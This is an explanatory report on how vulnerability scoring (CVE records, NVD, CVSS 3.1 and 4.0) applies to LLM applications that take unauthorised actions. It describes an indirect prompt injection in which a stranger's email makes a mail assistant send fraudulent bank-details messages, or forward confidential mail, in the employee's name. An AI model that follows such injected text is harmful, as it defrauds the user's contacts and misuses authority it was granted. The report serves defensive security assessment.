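# Vulnerability scoring for LLM application flaws that cause unauthorised actions

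## Vulnerability scores and LLM applications that can act

Vulnerability scoring rates known software flaws so that the people who run the software can decide which to fix first. Several standard rating systems exist, and they were developed around flaws such as memory errors and missing password checks, which let an attacker into a machine or a database. Applications built on large language models (LLMs) have added another kind of flaw. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the application then sends a message, deletes a file or runs a command, using permissions that its user granted. Since nobody has broken in, it is not obvious what a severity score should measure.

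### From a report to a place in the patch queue

The process usually starts when a researcher or a customer reports a flaw to the supplier. The flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and a short record, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers, and many CNAs are suppliers covering their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the CNA whose remit best fits the product. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root makes its own determination and can direct another CNA to assign an identifier. If the supplier has no CNA of its own, the US non-profit MITRE typically assigns the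 identifier as the "CNA of Last Resort".

After disclosing the flaw, the CNA has 72 hours to publish the record, which must name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. The CNA may also attach a severity score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then republishes the record.

Until April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, aimed to analyse every CVE and scored each one itself, even where the CNA had already done so. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although the agency processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, a backlog remained. NIST (2026) therefore announced that it would still list every CVE but analyse only priority ones, and would no longer routinely duplicate a CNA's score. According to Security Boulevard (2026), a CVE qualifies as a priority if it appears in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, affects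 software that the federal government uses, or affects software classed as critical under Executive Order 14028. A flaw in a start-up's AI assistant could easily meet none of these criteria. Its only score would then come from the CNA, which is often the company that wrote the flawed code. If the CNA supplied no score, there may be none, though users can email NIST to request one.

In the last step, the security team at the organisation that runs the software matches new vulnerability records against its inventory, ranks the matches and installs the fixes in that order. If the flaw is in a cloud-hosted assistant, the supplier may repair it on its own servers, leaving the customer nothing to install. The customer may still want to know what the assistant did before the repair.

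### Severity, probability and risk

Severity is how bad the consequences are if somebody exploits a flaw. Probability is how likely somebody is to exploit it within a given period. Risk combines the two for one organisation, with its particular machines, data and defences. Four systems come up constantly in this work, and they address different parts of the problem:

- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10.
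- EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.
- KEV, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, records exploitation that has already happened.
- SSVC, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree that leads an organisation to a priority for action, with no number attached.

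Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose a company has two unpatched flaws. Exploitation of flaw A would cost it $500,000 and has a 0.2% chance of happening in the next month. Exploitation of flaw B would cost $40,000 and has a 10% chance. The expected losses are $1,000 for A and $4,000 for B, so the company should fix B first, even though A would do more than twelve times the damage. If the company then switches off the feature that contains B, its risk from B drops to zero, while B's published severity and probability stay exactly where they were. (A CVSS score is not a sum of money, so multiplying it by an EPSS probability does not yield an expected loss.)

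### Applications that read text and act on it

An LLM application is software that passes text to a large language model and uses the output to answer or to act. To act, it needs tools, which are functions the model can invoke, such as sending mail, writing a file or running a command. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool request, program code around the model carries it out, usually with credentials that the user or developer supplied earlier. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out a series of such steps, typically feeding the result of each back to the model before the next.

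Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside something the application reads, such as an email or web page, and the attacker does not need to log in.

Prompt injection is hard to remove because the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stretch of text. SQL injection, where input from a web form ran as a database command, was a similar problem. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. Language models have no equivalent, so "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero", as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs. Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of LLM risks, told the same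 outlet that the comparison with SQL injection had once seemed apt, but that the hope of avoiding prompt injection by being careful enough had proved false.

For example, an employee might connect a mail assistant to a work account. The assistant reads incoming mail and has tools to send, forward and delete it. It uses an access token that the employee granted, so the mail server treats its requests as the employee's own. A stranger who knows only the employee's address sends an email containing instructions meant for the assistant. When the assistant next reads the inbox, the model follows them and calls the send tool. The employee's contacts receive a message from the employee's real account, in the employee's name, announcing new bank details. The bank account belongs to the stranger, and any customer who pays the next invoice into it loses the money.

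Several features of this attack make it hard to score. The stranger has no account on the system and has not stolen a password. The contacts suffer the heaviest losses, though they do not run the assistant and may never have heard of it. The employee may have done nothing, or may have asked for a summary of the morning's mail. The same email might work on one attempt in ten or on nine in ten, depending on the model.

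### The confused deputy

Security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

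Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. The compiler could not refuse to write in the system directory, because some users had legitimate reasons to send output there. A list of sensitive files would need updating every time somebody added one. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A user could then give the compiler only files that the user was already allowed to change. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition, in a programming-language setting, of a program's freedom from such attacks in *On access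 control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input should not influence trusted data.

The mail assistant has the same role as the compiler. It is the deputy, it holds the employee's authority, and the stranger uses that authority by supplying text. The mail server checks that the token is valid, which it is. An unauthorised action, then, is an operation that an application performs with permissions it validly holds but which the user or owner did not sanction. The term can mislead, since an access log would show the message as authorised even though nobody entitled to approve it had done so.

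The parallel is limited because the inputs differ. Tymshare's user typed a file name where one was expected, and Hardy insisted that the code handling it had been correct when written. The mail assistant receives ordinary prose, and the model has to determine which sentences are requests and who is making them. The old remedy, capabilities, still has some value, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends it for AI agents based on Hardy's story. If the assistant had held only a capability to reply to the sender of the current message, it could not have written to the contacts, even with the model completely fooled by the stranger's email. However, the employee could no longer have asked it to write to anyone else while it was handling that message.

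### Neighbouring kinds of harm

An LLM application can do damage without taking any unauthorised action. It can produce harmful text, such as an insulting draft or a false summary, which has no effect until a person reads it and acts. It can leak confidential data to an outsider. It can also contain an ordinary code-execution flaw, which lets an attacker run a program of their choice on the machine. The bank-details message does not fit any of these descriptions well. It took effect before the employee saw it, it disclosed no secret, and the code that sent it did what its developers wrote it to do.

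These categories can overlap, depending on the tools an application has. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a scenario very close to the mail assistant, in which an incoming email makes an assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The forwarding is an unauthorised action that causes a leak. If an agent has a tool that runs shell commands, an injected instruction amounts to code execution. False text becomes an action once another program uses it as input. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that hallucinates a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, sending an engineer after a problem that does not exist.

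That last case involves no attacker. OWASP's category of excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to malfunction, including hallucination. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness that somebody can exploit, with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. An assistant that deletes the wrong folder by mistake may harm its user as much as one that a stranger has manipulated, but scores attached to CVEs are designed for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

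Even when a stranger is involved, a CNA has to judge whether there is a vulnerability to record. The CVE Program forbids CNAs to decide this on the type of technology alone, and lists artificial intelligence among its examples. It also tells them to count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, which would seem to cover an assistant that sends messages without confirmation by default. However, under another rule, the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count, and a supplier could argue that its injection filter is such a technique. That argument is weaker when the complaint is about the message that was sent, because the programme lists an increase in an attacker's access as an example of a security impact. A CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier.

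Some reports are published with neither a CVE identifier nor a CVSS score. *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency (LLM08)* (Kriplani, 2025), a note from the CERT Coordination Center, describes voice agents that attackers could use for mass phishing calls. The center, a US body that mediates between researchers and suppliers, notified Retell AI in August 2025 and four other companies in September, but had not received a statement from any of them by late November. The note also stretches the term "excessive agency", since the attackers it describes instruct the voice agents themselves. The agents do what the person in charge of them wants, so this is not a confused deputy problem.

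### Excessive agency in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes: more functions than the application needs, more permissions than it needs, and too much freedom to act without approval. A tool that only summarises mail is easy to repair, because the developer can remove the send function or request read-only access. The mail assistant is harder to repair because its user wants it to send mail. The main remedy left on OWASP's list is to make the user approve each message, which removes part of the reason for having an assistant. Limiting how many messages it can send per hour would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack. Approval can also change a flaw's severity rating. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that one security firm rated a flaw in a browser assistant as high by default, and as critical once the user let the assistant act without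 asking.

In early August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, in which excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

| Category | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
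| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For this one, ReversingLabs reports, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them, about 86%, to sort them by category. The practitioners' vote kept three-quarters of the weight, and the incident data got one quarter. The project leaders explained that one noisy year of data should not overturn a consensus, but that a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry when practitioners' beliefs differed greatly from the evidence.

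The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. It would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if the classifiers had filed injected actions under their effect instead of their cause. The second possibility matters here because OWASP names prompt injection as a common trigger of excessive agency, so an incident like the bank-details message could reasonably go under either heading.

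The case for ranking excessive agency third is firmer. In the release accompanying the list, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, who says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this entry. Bargury is chief technology officer of Zenity, an agent-security company with a commercial interest in the subject. Invicti also reports the agreement, though it says vote and data match fully only for sensitive information disclosure. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency also restricts its ability to find and close its own security gaps. This argument concerns the remedy and does not challenge the incident counts.

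Each entry on the list covers a whole category of flaw, so a security team cannot use it to decide whether the mail assistant's flaw should score a 5 or a 9, or whether to fix it before the database bug next to it in the queue. OWASP has a separate scoring system for individual agents, AIVSS, which starts from a CVSS score and adds to it.

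## How CVSS calculates a severity score

CVSS turns an analyst's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions into a score from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the non-profit that owns CVSS, published the current rules in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). Version 3.1, from 2019, remains in use, and the two versions can give the same flaw different scores.

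Each question is called a "metric", and the vector is the list of abbreviated answers. Anyone who publishes a score is supposed to publish the vector with it, so that readers can see how the score was calculated.

### The eight base metrics of version 3.1

A base score covers only the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. In version 3.1, FIRST assigns a numeric weight to each possible value of every metric except scope, which determines the formula.

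| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away can the attacker exploit the flaw? | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), High 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) |
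| User Interaction (UI) | Must somebody other than the attacker do something? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Can the harm spread beyond the part of the system that the flawed component's own access controls govern? | Unchanged or Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information does the attacker get to see? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far can the attacker corrupt information? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
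| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker stop the system from working? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A High impact means a total loss, or a partial loss with direct and serious consequences. Stealing one administrator password therefore counts as High for confidentiality. Low covers limited losses without such consequences. If an assistant sends a message in somebody else's name, integrity is the metric most likely to apply.

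Scope is the hardest of the eight metrics to judge. It changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. For example, an attacker inside a virtual machine might reach files on the host computer. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, even if it has its own access controls.

### A worked example

The calculation starts with an impact sub-score (ISS), which combines the three kinds of damage:

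ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Under this formula each additional loss adds less than the one before. One High impact gives an ISS of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91. The ISS then feeds into one of two impact formulas:

- Scope unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

The other half of the score measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

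Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope has changed. It is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is.

Suppose a flaw's vector begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which means that an attacker can exploit it over the network, with low complexity and without an account or help from a user. Scope is unchanged, and the only impact is a High one on integrity, so the attacker can corrupt the system's data but cannot read it or halt the system.

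1. ISS = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
4. The sum, before rounding of the parts, is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

Changing the answers shows how much each one matters:

| Change to the vector | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 7.5 |
| User Interaction: Required | 6.5 |
| Attack Complexity: High | 5.9 |
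| Integrity: Low | 5.3 |
| Scope: Changed | 8.6 |
| Confidentiality and Availability: High as well | 9.8 |

The fifteenth-power term hardly matters for most flaws. It subtracts 0.0003 from the impact in the changed-scope case above, and about 0.6 when all three impacts are High.

The constants came from the judgment of FIRST's CVSS working group, not from measurements of damage. The group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted them into low, medium, high and critical. It then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those ratings. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values that its members considered "high" can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

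### Severity bands and the reasonable worst case

CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 use the same severity bands. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low, except that a score of 0 is None. These bands are optional, but many people see only the label. In the worked example, requiring user interaction lowers the flaw from High to Medium, so the label depends on whether asking an assistant to summarise the inbox counts as interaction.

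Analysts have to assume a reasonable worst case. They score the software in the configuration the attack needs, and they assume the attacker knows its general set-up and default defences. If an attack on a mail assistant works only when the user has turned on automatic sending, the analyst scores the assistant with automatic sending on.

The word "reasonable" limits this pessimism. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) illustrates the limit with two flaws that each reveal an administrator's password. In the first, a remote attacker obtains the password from a web server, but the analyst does not know whether the attacker can reach a login prompt, so the analyst counts only the loss of confidentiality. In the second, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and can log back in as the administrator, so the analyst also counts the damage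 to integrity and availability.

Scoring a flaw in a software library takes more guesswork, because the analyst cannot know every program that will use the library. For a library that converts images, FIRST recommends assuming that programs will pass it images from strangers on the internet and run it with high privileges. The maker of a product that uses the library should then score the flaw again for that product. If the product never calls the faulty function, the flaw's score for that product is 0.

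### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 drops scope. Instead, the analyst rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems harmed through it, called subsequent systems. When a flaw in a web application affects its visitors' browsers, the application is the vulnerable system and the browsers are subsequent systems. Version 3.1 recorded only one set of impacts, for whichever component suffered more, so the vector omitted the lesser harm.

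CVSS version 4.0 splits Attack Complexity into two metrics. Attack Complexity now covers only the work of getting past security measures, such as randomising a program's memory layout. A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), covers conditions that exist for other reasons, such as a race condition, where the attacker's request has to arrive at the right moment. FIRST made the change because defeating a security measure can take far more skill than repeating an attack until the timing works, yet version 3.1 reduced the score equally for both. A model that follows an injected instruction only some of the time fits neither metric neatly.

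User Interaction now has three values. None means that only the attacker is involved. Passive means that a user is involved involuntarily, for example by viewing a web page that an attacker has altered. Active means that the user does something specific and deliberate, such as importing a file or dismissing a security warning.

### From a formula to a lookup table

The larger change is that version 4.0 has no weights like those in the table above. With the optional metrics, there are about 15 million possible vectors but only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. FIRST therefore grouped related metrics into sets and divided each set into severity levels.

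| Metrics considered together | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Attack Vector, Privileges Required, User Interaction | 3 |
| Attack Complexity, Attack Requirements | 2 |
| Impacts on the vulnerable system, together with how much the organisation depends on it | 5 |
| Impacts on subsequent systems | 3 |
| Exploit Maturity (whether attacks or attack code exist) | 3 |

Multiplying the levels gives 270 groups of vectors. A published base score can fall into only 36 of them, because the rest require information that the customer adds.

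Experts from the CVSS working group compared the groups in pairs and judged which was more severe. FIRST fed their answers into Elo, the method that ranks chess players by their game results. Five of the working group's 30 or more members then marked where they thought each severity band should begin, and FIRST averaged their choices. Within each band, a clustering algorithm gave the same score to groups with similar Elo ratings. This produced a table with one score for each group.

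That score belongs to the most severe vector in the group. For any other vector, CVSS calculates a reduction for each set of metrics, based on how far the vector lies towards the bottom of its group and on the gap between the group's score and the next one down. It then subtracts the average reduction from the group's score.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026, has figures that show both steps. A flaw that gives a remote attacker complete control of a device, with no effect on other systems, scores 9.3. If the attacker must be on an adjacent network, the flaw belongs to a lower group and scores 8.7. If the attacker needs local access, the flaw stays in that lower group but is one level further down, and scores 8.6.

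The grouping also affects the two metrics that replaced the old Attack Complexity. They share a set with only two levels, one for flaws with neither high complexity nor an attack requirement and one for all other flaws. Once a flaw has one of these obstacles, adding the other makes no difference. In the guide's example, the score is 7.7 with High complexity and stays at 7.7 after the analyst adds an attack requirement. The final score therefore may not reflect the distinction that FIRST wanted, even though the new metrics record it.

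In CVSS version 4.0, the closest equivalent of the earlier worked example has a High integrity impact on the vulnerable system and no other impact. It scores 8.7, compared with 7.5 in version 3.1, so a security team that mixes scores from the two versions may rank flaws in the wrong order.

### Adjusting the base score

Suppliers normally publish only base metrics. The organisation that runs the software can add two further groups, which change the score.

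The threat group in version 4.0 has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, which can be Attacked, Proof-of-Concept or Unreported. If nobody sets it, it defaults to Attacked, even though only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits, according to FIRST. Version 3.1 calls this group "temporal" and also includes metrics for whether a fix exists and how certain the report is. Each temporal metric multiplies the base score by a number no greater than 1. If no exploit code exists and the supplier has issued a fix, the worked example falls from 7.5 to 6.5 (7.5 × 0.91 × 0.95, rounded up).

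Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. Some replace a base metric's value. For example, a company that makes its mail assistant ask before sending anything could change User Interaction to Active. Others record how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm the organisation. In version 3.1 these can raise or lower the score. The worked example scores 9.3 where integrity is highly important and 5.7 where it is not. In version 4.0 the default is high importance, so these metrics can only lower the score.

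The combined effect can be large. In the guide, the 9.3 flaw drops to 6.4 if the system is on an isolated network with an intrusion prevention system, the attacker needs administrator rights and favourable timing, and only proof-of-concept code exists. With more defences and no reported exploit code, it drops to 0.1. FIRST recommends checking that each defence works before counting it in the score.

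Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which add information without changing the score. They cover whether people could be injured, whether attackers can automate the attack, how well the system recovers, how much an attacker gains from one success, how much effort the response takes and how urgent the supplier considers the flaw. Each organisation can decide how to use them.

### What a base score leaves out

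FIRST says that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The score leaves out the number of affected customers, financial losses, regulatory duties and damage to reputation. FIRST stressed this in version 3.1 after concerns that people were using base scores in place of a full risk assessment. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had already made the same complaint. Manion, who worked at the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), had contributed to CVSS.

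To discourage the habit, version 4.0 names each score after the metrics it uses. A score from base metrics alone is CVSS-B. Adding threat metrics makes it CVSS-BT, adding environmental metrics makes it CVSS-BE, and adding both makes it CVSS-BTE. FIRST considers only CVSS-BTE to be much closer to risk, and only if the organisation uses the extra metrics thoroughly.

### Can labels be multiplied?

Another criticism is that CVSS does arithmetic on ordinal labels. None, Low and High have an order but no defined distance between them, yet version 3.1 converts them to 0, 0.22 and 0.56 and multiplies, as if High were about two and a half times Low. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) objected in *Time to Change the CVSS?* that this kind of arithmetic has no clear meaning.

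The flaw in the worked example scores 7.5 with one High impact and would score 7.3 with three Low impacts instead. If the weight for Low were 0.25 rather than 0.22, the three Low impacts would score 7.6, more than the one High impact. The definition of Low gives no reason to prefer either weight, so the definitions alone cannot determine which version of the flaw should score higher.

The defence of the formula is that it only has to reproduce expert judgement. *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) describes roughly that process, in which experts ranked severity and then created mathematics to fit. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, by Mell, Spring and colleagues for NIST, tested the fit and found that version 3 scores differed from the opinion of the CVSS maintainers by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the formula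 does what its designers wanted, but it does not give the scores a unit. It also cannot show that the maintainers' judgement of severity was right, because that judgement was the standard of comparison.

CVSS scores are also imprecise. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* applies the half-point margin of error to a score of 8.9. If errors follow a normal distribution, that flaw has about a 60% chance of being high severity and a 40% chance of being critical. A rule that treats only scores of 9.0 and above as emergencies would still exclude it.

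Version 4.0 partly addresses the objection. Experts compared whole groups of vectors, so the order of the groups no longer depends on the weight of Low. The gap between two groups' Elo ratings also predicts how often an expert would call one more severe than the other. But FIRST then fitted the groups into each severity band separately to keep the old boundaries, so half a point in the High band may not represent the same difference in expert opinion as half a point in the Critical band. The adjustment within each group also treats the steps between labels as equal, although its effect is usually small.

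A team can therefore use version 4.0 scores to rank flaws with more confidence than before, but it still has no basis for treating a 9.0 as twice as severe as a 4.5 or for averaging scores. CERT/CC avoids this problem in its implementation of version 4.0 by keeping FIRST's groups but arranging them as decision tables, which produce a severity band with no number.

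## What an unauthorised action damages

CVSS covers three kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst scoring the mail assistant's flaw has to describe a fraudulent message in those terms. A flaw that causes none of these losses scores 0 and, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, should not have a CVE record.

### Three kinds of loss

FIRST defines all three in terms of information and the systems that handle it:

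- Confidentiality means that only authorised users can see information.
- Integrity is the "trustworthiness and veracity of information". An attacker damages it by changing data without authorisation.
- Availability means that the system itself works, whether it is a website, a database or an email service.

Availability covers only how well the service runs, not whether its data survives. In FIRST's example, an attacker who deletes every web file in a directory affects only integrity, because the web server is still running. By the same reasoning, an assistant that empties the employee's inbox has not made the mail service unavailable. It would affect availability if it sent so many messages that the mail server slowed down or stopped.

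The bank-details message discloses no secret and leaves the mail server running, so if the analyst considers only that message, any score above 0 has to come from integrity.

### The case for an integrity loss

Most tools that take actions do so by writing data. Sending a message adds a record to the Sent folder, buying a laptop creates an order, and unlocking a door changes the state that the lock's controller stores. An unauthorised change makes the data less trustworthy. For example, the Sent folder may now contain a message that the employee appears to have written but did not write. By this argument, every unauthorised write is a loss of integrity, and the analyst only has to choose between Low and High.

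FIRST tells analysts to count the increase in access that results from the attack. The attack let the stranger send mail in the employee's name, which the stranger could not do before. This counts as a gain in privileges even though the assistant already had permission to send mail and its permissions did not change, because the attacker is the stranger, not the assistant.

Version 4.0 adds another reason, because its definition of integrity covers repudiation, where somebody can deny an important action and the records don't show who was responsible. FIRST applies this to an attacker who impersonates another user with the same privileges. The attacker can do nothing new on the system except act under somebody else's name, and that counts as an integrity loss. The stranger does much the same through the assistant. An employee who did send a damaging message could also blame an injected email,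 and if the log shows only a valid token, the company may be unable to tell who was responsible.

### What altered data leaves out

This argument considers only the data that changed, but the worst harm may lie elsewhere. Suppose the stranger can make the assistant send the contacts either of two messages, one saying that Thursday's meeting starts at ten and the other giving the new bank details. Each adds one record to the Sent folder, but a contact who believes the message about the bank account might lose $25,000.

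The definition of a High integrity impact mentions serious consequences, but FIRST means consequences for the affected system, and a mail server works just as well after delivering a fraudulent invoice. A literal reading would therefore rate both messages Low. CVSS doesn't cover financial loss in any case, and the reasonable worst case includes only outcomes that the analyst is confident an attacker can achieve, which rules out assuming that a contact will pay.

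Commitments fit even less well. If a purchasing assistant accepts a supplier's terms, the contract database gains an accurate record of the acceptance, and the dispute is about whether the company is bound by those terms. Other actions write almost no data. An attacker who makes an assistant run thousands of paid database searches may alter no important data and learn no secrets, leaving the victim with only a large bill.

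The usual reply is that a base score is not meant to include such consequences, and that the customer should add them through environmental metrics or its own risk analysis. One environmental metric, the integrity requirement, records how badly a loss of integrity would affect "the organization or individuals associated with the organization". FIRST gives employees and customers as examples of these individuals, so the deceived contacts can count if they are customers. FIRST recommends a High requirement for systems that hold records of money transactions and at least Medium for data that people use to make business decisions, and it suggests Low for a cafeteria's menu display.

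The effect depends on the version of CVSS and on the integrity impact that the supplier chose. These figures assume a remote attack with no obstacles and no other impact:

| Supplier's integrity impact | Low requirement | No requirement set | High requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, version 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| High, version 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Low, version 4.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
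| High, version 4.0 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

In version 4.0, if the supplier has chosen Low, the customer's integrity requirement does not change the score. The customer can override the supplier's choice by setting Modified Integrity to High, which gives 8.7. But that means rejecting the supplier's assessment, when the customer may only have wanted to record that its mailbox handles invoices. The requirement also applies only to the vulnerable system, so it does not change the score for harm that the analyst places in a subsequent system.

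CVSS version 2 had a more direct way to record these consequences, an environmental metric called collateral damage potential. An example on Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, uses it for damage to a bank's reputation. Later versions dropped the metric, but FIRST allows other organisations to add their own metric groups if they leave the existing metrics and formulas unchanged.

The reply correctly describes how CVSS is supposed to work. But the contacts do not run the assistant, so they have no environmental score to adjust, and the company that does run it may not count the contacts' losses. The supplier can still publish a score of 5.3 for a flaw that costs other people a lot of money.

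### Four scores for one assistant

Suppose an analyst using CVSS version 3.1 decides that the stranger can attack the mail assistant over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N). All of these choices are disputable, but holding them fixed shows how much the score depends on the impact metrics alone. The exploitability subscore is therefore 3.89 in every row.

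| Impact | ISS | Impact sub-score | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity Low | 0.22 | 1.41 | 1.41 + 3.89 = 5.30 | 5.3 |
| Integrity High | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.48 before rounding the parts | 7.5 |
| Integrity High, scope changed | 0.56 | 3.99 | 1.08 × (3.99 + 3.89) = 8.51 | 8.6 |
| Integrity and confidentiality High, scope changed | 0.81 | 5.76 | 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) = 10.4 | 10.0 (the maximum) |

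An analyst can defend a score of 5.3 by arguing that the attack changes little. The stranger adds a message but leaves existing mail unchanged and does no serious harm to the mail server. FIRST's definition of Low also covers attackers who do not control the consequence of a change, and here the model might reword the stranger's text in a way that spoils the fraud.

The argument for 7.5 is that a small change can still be serious. One false payment instruction can do as much damage as a stolen administrator password, which counts as High for confidentiality. The weak point is that the serious consequence has to fall on the mail system, and a customer's bank balance is not part of that system. The analyst can answer that if strangers can send invoices from a business mailbox, its contacts can no longer trust any message from it, so the mailbox has lost much of its purpose.

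A score of 8.6 is based on the same judgement of integrity and on the view that the assistant and the mail server are separate products with separate access controls, so the damage has crossed a boundary.

The score of 10.0 assumes that the bank-details message is only one use of the flaw. The assistant can also read the inbox and forward mail, so a stranger who can make it send a message can probably also make it forward a confidential contract or a password-reset link. Counting these uses follows the rule about the reasonable worst case, since a base score is supposed to rate the flaw and not one particular attack.

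Given this assistant's tools, High is the easiest rating to justify for both integrity and confidentiality. That gives a score of 9.1 if scope is unchanged and 10.0 if it is changed. The 5.3 score would suit a more limited assistant, such as one that can reply to the current message but cannot open older mail or write to anyone else.

Analysts disagree about these metrics for ordinary software too. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Sophos Limited as of 11/18/2025* (2025) compares two assessments of CVE-2020-36692, a flaw in a product from the security company Sophos. One assessment, which scores 6.5, has unchanged scope, High integrity impact and no loss of confidentiality. The other, which scores 5.4, has changed scope and Low impact on both integrity and confidentiality. The assessments also differ on whether the attacker needs an account.

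### Where the vulnerable system ends

In version 3.1, scope depends on security authorities, which are mechanisms that enforce access control, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. Users found scope confusing and hard to measure, according to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*. Version 4.0 dropped the metric, but the analyst still has to decide what belongs to the vulnerable system. FIRST describes a system as computing logic with "a coherent function and set of security policies", such as a product that serves a purpose for its customer. As in version 3.1, a system that exists solely to serve another counts as part of that other system.

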